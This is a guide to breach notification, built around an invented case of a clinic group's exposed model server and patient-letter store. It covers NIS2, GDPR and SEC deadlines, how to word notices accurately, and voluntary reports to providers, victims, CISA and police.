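In this invented case, a group of private clinics with 120 staff in an EU country runs a model server with a document store. NIS2 covers the group because of its sector and size. On a Friday evening, an administrator finds that the store accepts requests from a mobile phone without a password.

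| Time | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 6 Nov, 18:30 | The administrator finds the open store | The group counts from here |
| Fri, 18:50 | The administrator blocks outside access and starts saving records | |
| Fri, 21:00 | Settings in Git show exposure since 5 October, and the store holds letters about 3,200 patients | |
| Sat 7 Nov, 15:00 | The group sends its NIS2 early warning | Sat, 18:30 |
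| Sun 8 Nov | Logs from 28 October onwards show strangers listing the store's collections, but not reading letters; earlier logs are gone | |
| Mon 9 Nov, 16:00 | The group sends its first GDPR notice and its fuller NIS2 notice | Mon, 18:30 |
| Thu 12 Nov | The hosting company's traffic records show 640 MB going to an unfamiliar address on 14 October | |
| Fri 13 Nov | The group updates both authorities and writes to the patients | Without undue delay |
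| Wed 9 Dec | The group sends its final NIS2 report | Wed 9 Dec |

The group counts the GDPR deadline from the discovery. It could argue that the clock started two and a half hours later, at 21:00 on Friday, when it confirmed that the store held patients' letters, but the extra time isn't worth an argument. It sends the NIS2 warning because the disclosure of diagnoses could cause patients considerable harm. In the warning, the group has to say whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. On Saturday, it can answer that it doesn't know yet.

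By Monday evening, the group still has no records for 23 of the 32 days. Its first notice to the data-protection authority could read:

```
On 6 November at 18:30 we found that a document database could be
reached from the internet without a password. We closed it at 18:50.
```

KNOWN    The database had been open since 5 October. It holds letters
         about approximately 3,200 patients, including diagnoses.
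         Since 28 October, strangers have listed its collections. Our
         logs for that period show no request for a letter.
LIKELY   Strangers also found the database before 28 October, because
         automated scans usually find open servers within days.
UNKNOWN  Whether anyone read or copied letters from 5 to 28 October.
         We have no logs for that period.
EFFECTS  If someone copied the letters, they could expose patients'
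         diagnoses or use them to write convincing fraudulent e-mails.
NEXT     We have asked our hosting company for traffic records and
         will send an update by 13 November.
CONTACT  Our data-protection officer, whose details are attached.
```

This covers what Article 33 requires: the nature of the breach, the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records, a contact, the likely consequences, and the measures the group has taken or plans to take. The group should also give the number of records once it has counted them.

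Thursday's traffic records show a transfer of 640 MB, about the right size for a complete copy of the 610 MB store with some network overhead. Because the records don't show what the data was, the update should describe a copy of the whole store as likely, not known. That is enough to make the risk to patients high, so the group writes to them the next day. The letter explains in plain language what happened, what the consequences might be, what the group is doing and whom to contact.

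Waiting for the traffic records before writing to patients was defensible because an answer was only days away. If the hosting company had kept no traffic records, the group should have written to patients early in the week and told them it could not find out whether anyone had read their letters.

If the group were a US-listed company and decided on Thursday that the incident was material, it would have until Wednesday 18 November to file Form 8-K. It could state in the filing that the number of copied letters was still unknown, and would amend the filing later. A company that discloses an incident before deciding whether it is material should use Item 8.01 of the form instead of Item 1.05, according to SEC staff guidance summarised by the law firm Goodwin (2024).

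### Wording that stays true

A disclosure can mislead even when every statement in it is accurate. In October 2024 the SEC charged four companies over how they had described breaches. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* that two, Check Point and Unisys, kept describing breaches as a general or hypothetical risk after learning of real ones. The other two, Avaya and Mimecast, disclosed their breaches but, the SEC alleged, left out important details. Avaya's disclosure referred to a "limited number" of e-mail messages, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Alleges 4 Companies Downplayed Cybersecurity Incident in Public Disclosures*.

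Those cases concerned statements to investors, but the same mistakes are easy to make in a letter to a customer or an authority.

| Draft wording | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "We have no evidence of access" | It is also true if nobody kept logs | "Our logs from 28 October show no access to letters. We have no earlier logs." |
| "A limited number of patients may be affected" | It hides a number the group knows | "The database held letters about approximately 3,200 patients" |
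| "Hackers stole your records" | Nobody has confirmed it | "Someone probably copied the database on 14 October" |
| "Unauthorised access could occur" | It presents a past event as a future risk | "Strangers reached the database in October" |

Every statement marked as likely should include the reason, so readers can judge it and the owner can withdraw it if the reason turns out to be wrong. One person should keep the master list of facts and use it for every notice. Otherwise the authority may read "approximately 3,200 patients" while a customer reads "a few hundred". Public notices don't need technical detail that would help another attacker. The SEC, for example, doesn't require companies to describe weaknesses in enough detail to hinder their response.

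### Notices that help other people

Some of the most useful notices are not legally required. If an intruder may have taken a provider key, the owner should tell the model or cloud provider as soon as the key no longer works. The message should include the key's ID, the times of the suspicious calls and the addresses they came from, but not the key itself. The provider may find that someone has misused other customers' keys from the same addresses. An early report also helps the owner dispute the bill, though it doesn't guarantee a refund.

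If strangers used the server to attack someone else, the owner should warn the target quickly. A useful warning includes the target's address, the time in UTC and what the attacker tried to do. For the French auction site that Zenity Labs saw under attack, it would also have included the name of the tool, Strix, so that the site's staff knew what to look for. The owner should send the warning to a security contact listed on the target's website, or ask the national response team to pass it on.

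Stored prompts may also contain passwords that the attacker stole from other victims. The owner should tell each victim which accounts to secure, without sending the passwords by ordinary e-mail. Whether the owner has a legal duty to these people depends on national law and on the owner's role in handling the data, but the owner shouldn't wait for legal advice before warning them.

National response teams can connect incidents that each victim would think were unrelated. Under NIS2, organisations outside its scope can report voluntarily without taking on extra obligations. In the United States, only federal civilian agencies currently have to report to CISA, but anyone can. Mascellino reports that CISA introduced a more detailed form on 9 November. It records whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and describes the attacker's actions using MITRE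 ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. A separate programme can protect the submitted information from public disclosure.

A police report is worth filing if someone stole money or credentials, or attacked others through the server. Police can ask hosting companies and payment services for records the owner can't get, and an insurer may ask for the case number. The owner should give the police copies of the evidence and keep the originals.

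Reporting to the police doesn't satisfy or pause the other duties. If investigators ask the owner to keep quiet, the owner should get the request in writing and ask the data-protection authority how it affects notices to the people concerned. The US Attorney General can allow an SEC filing to be delayed, initially for up to 30 days, after determining that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A request from local police is not enough to delay the filing.
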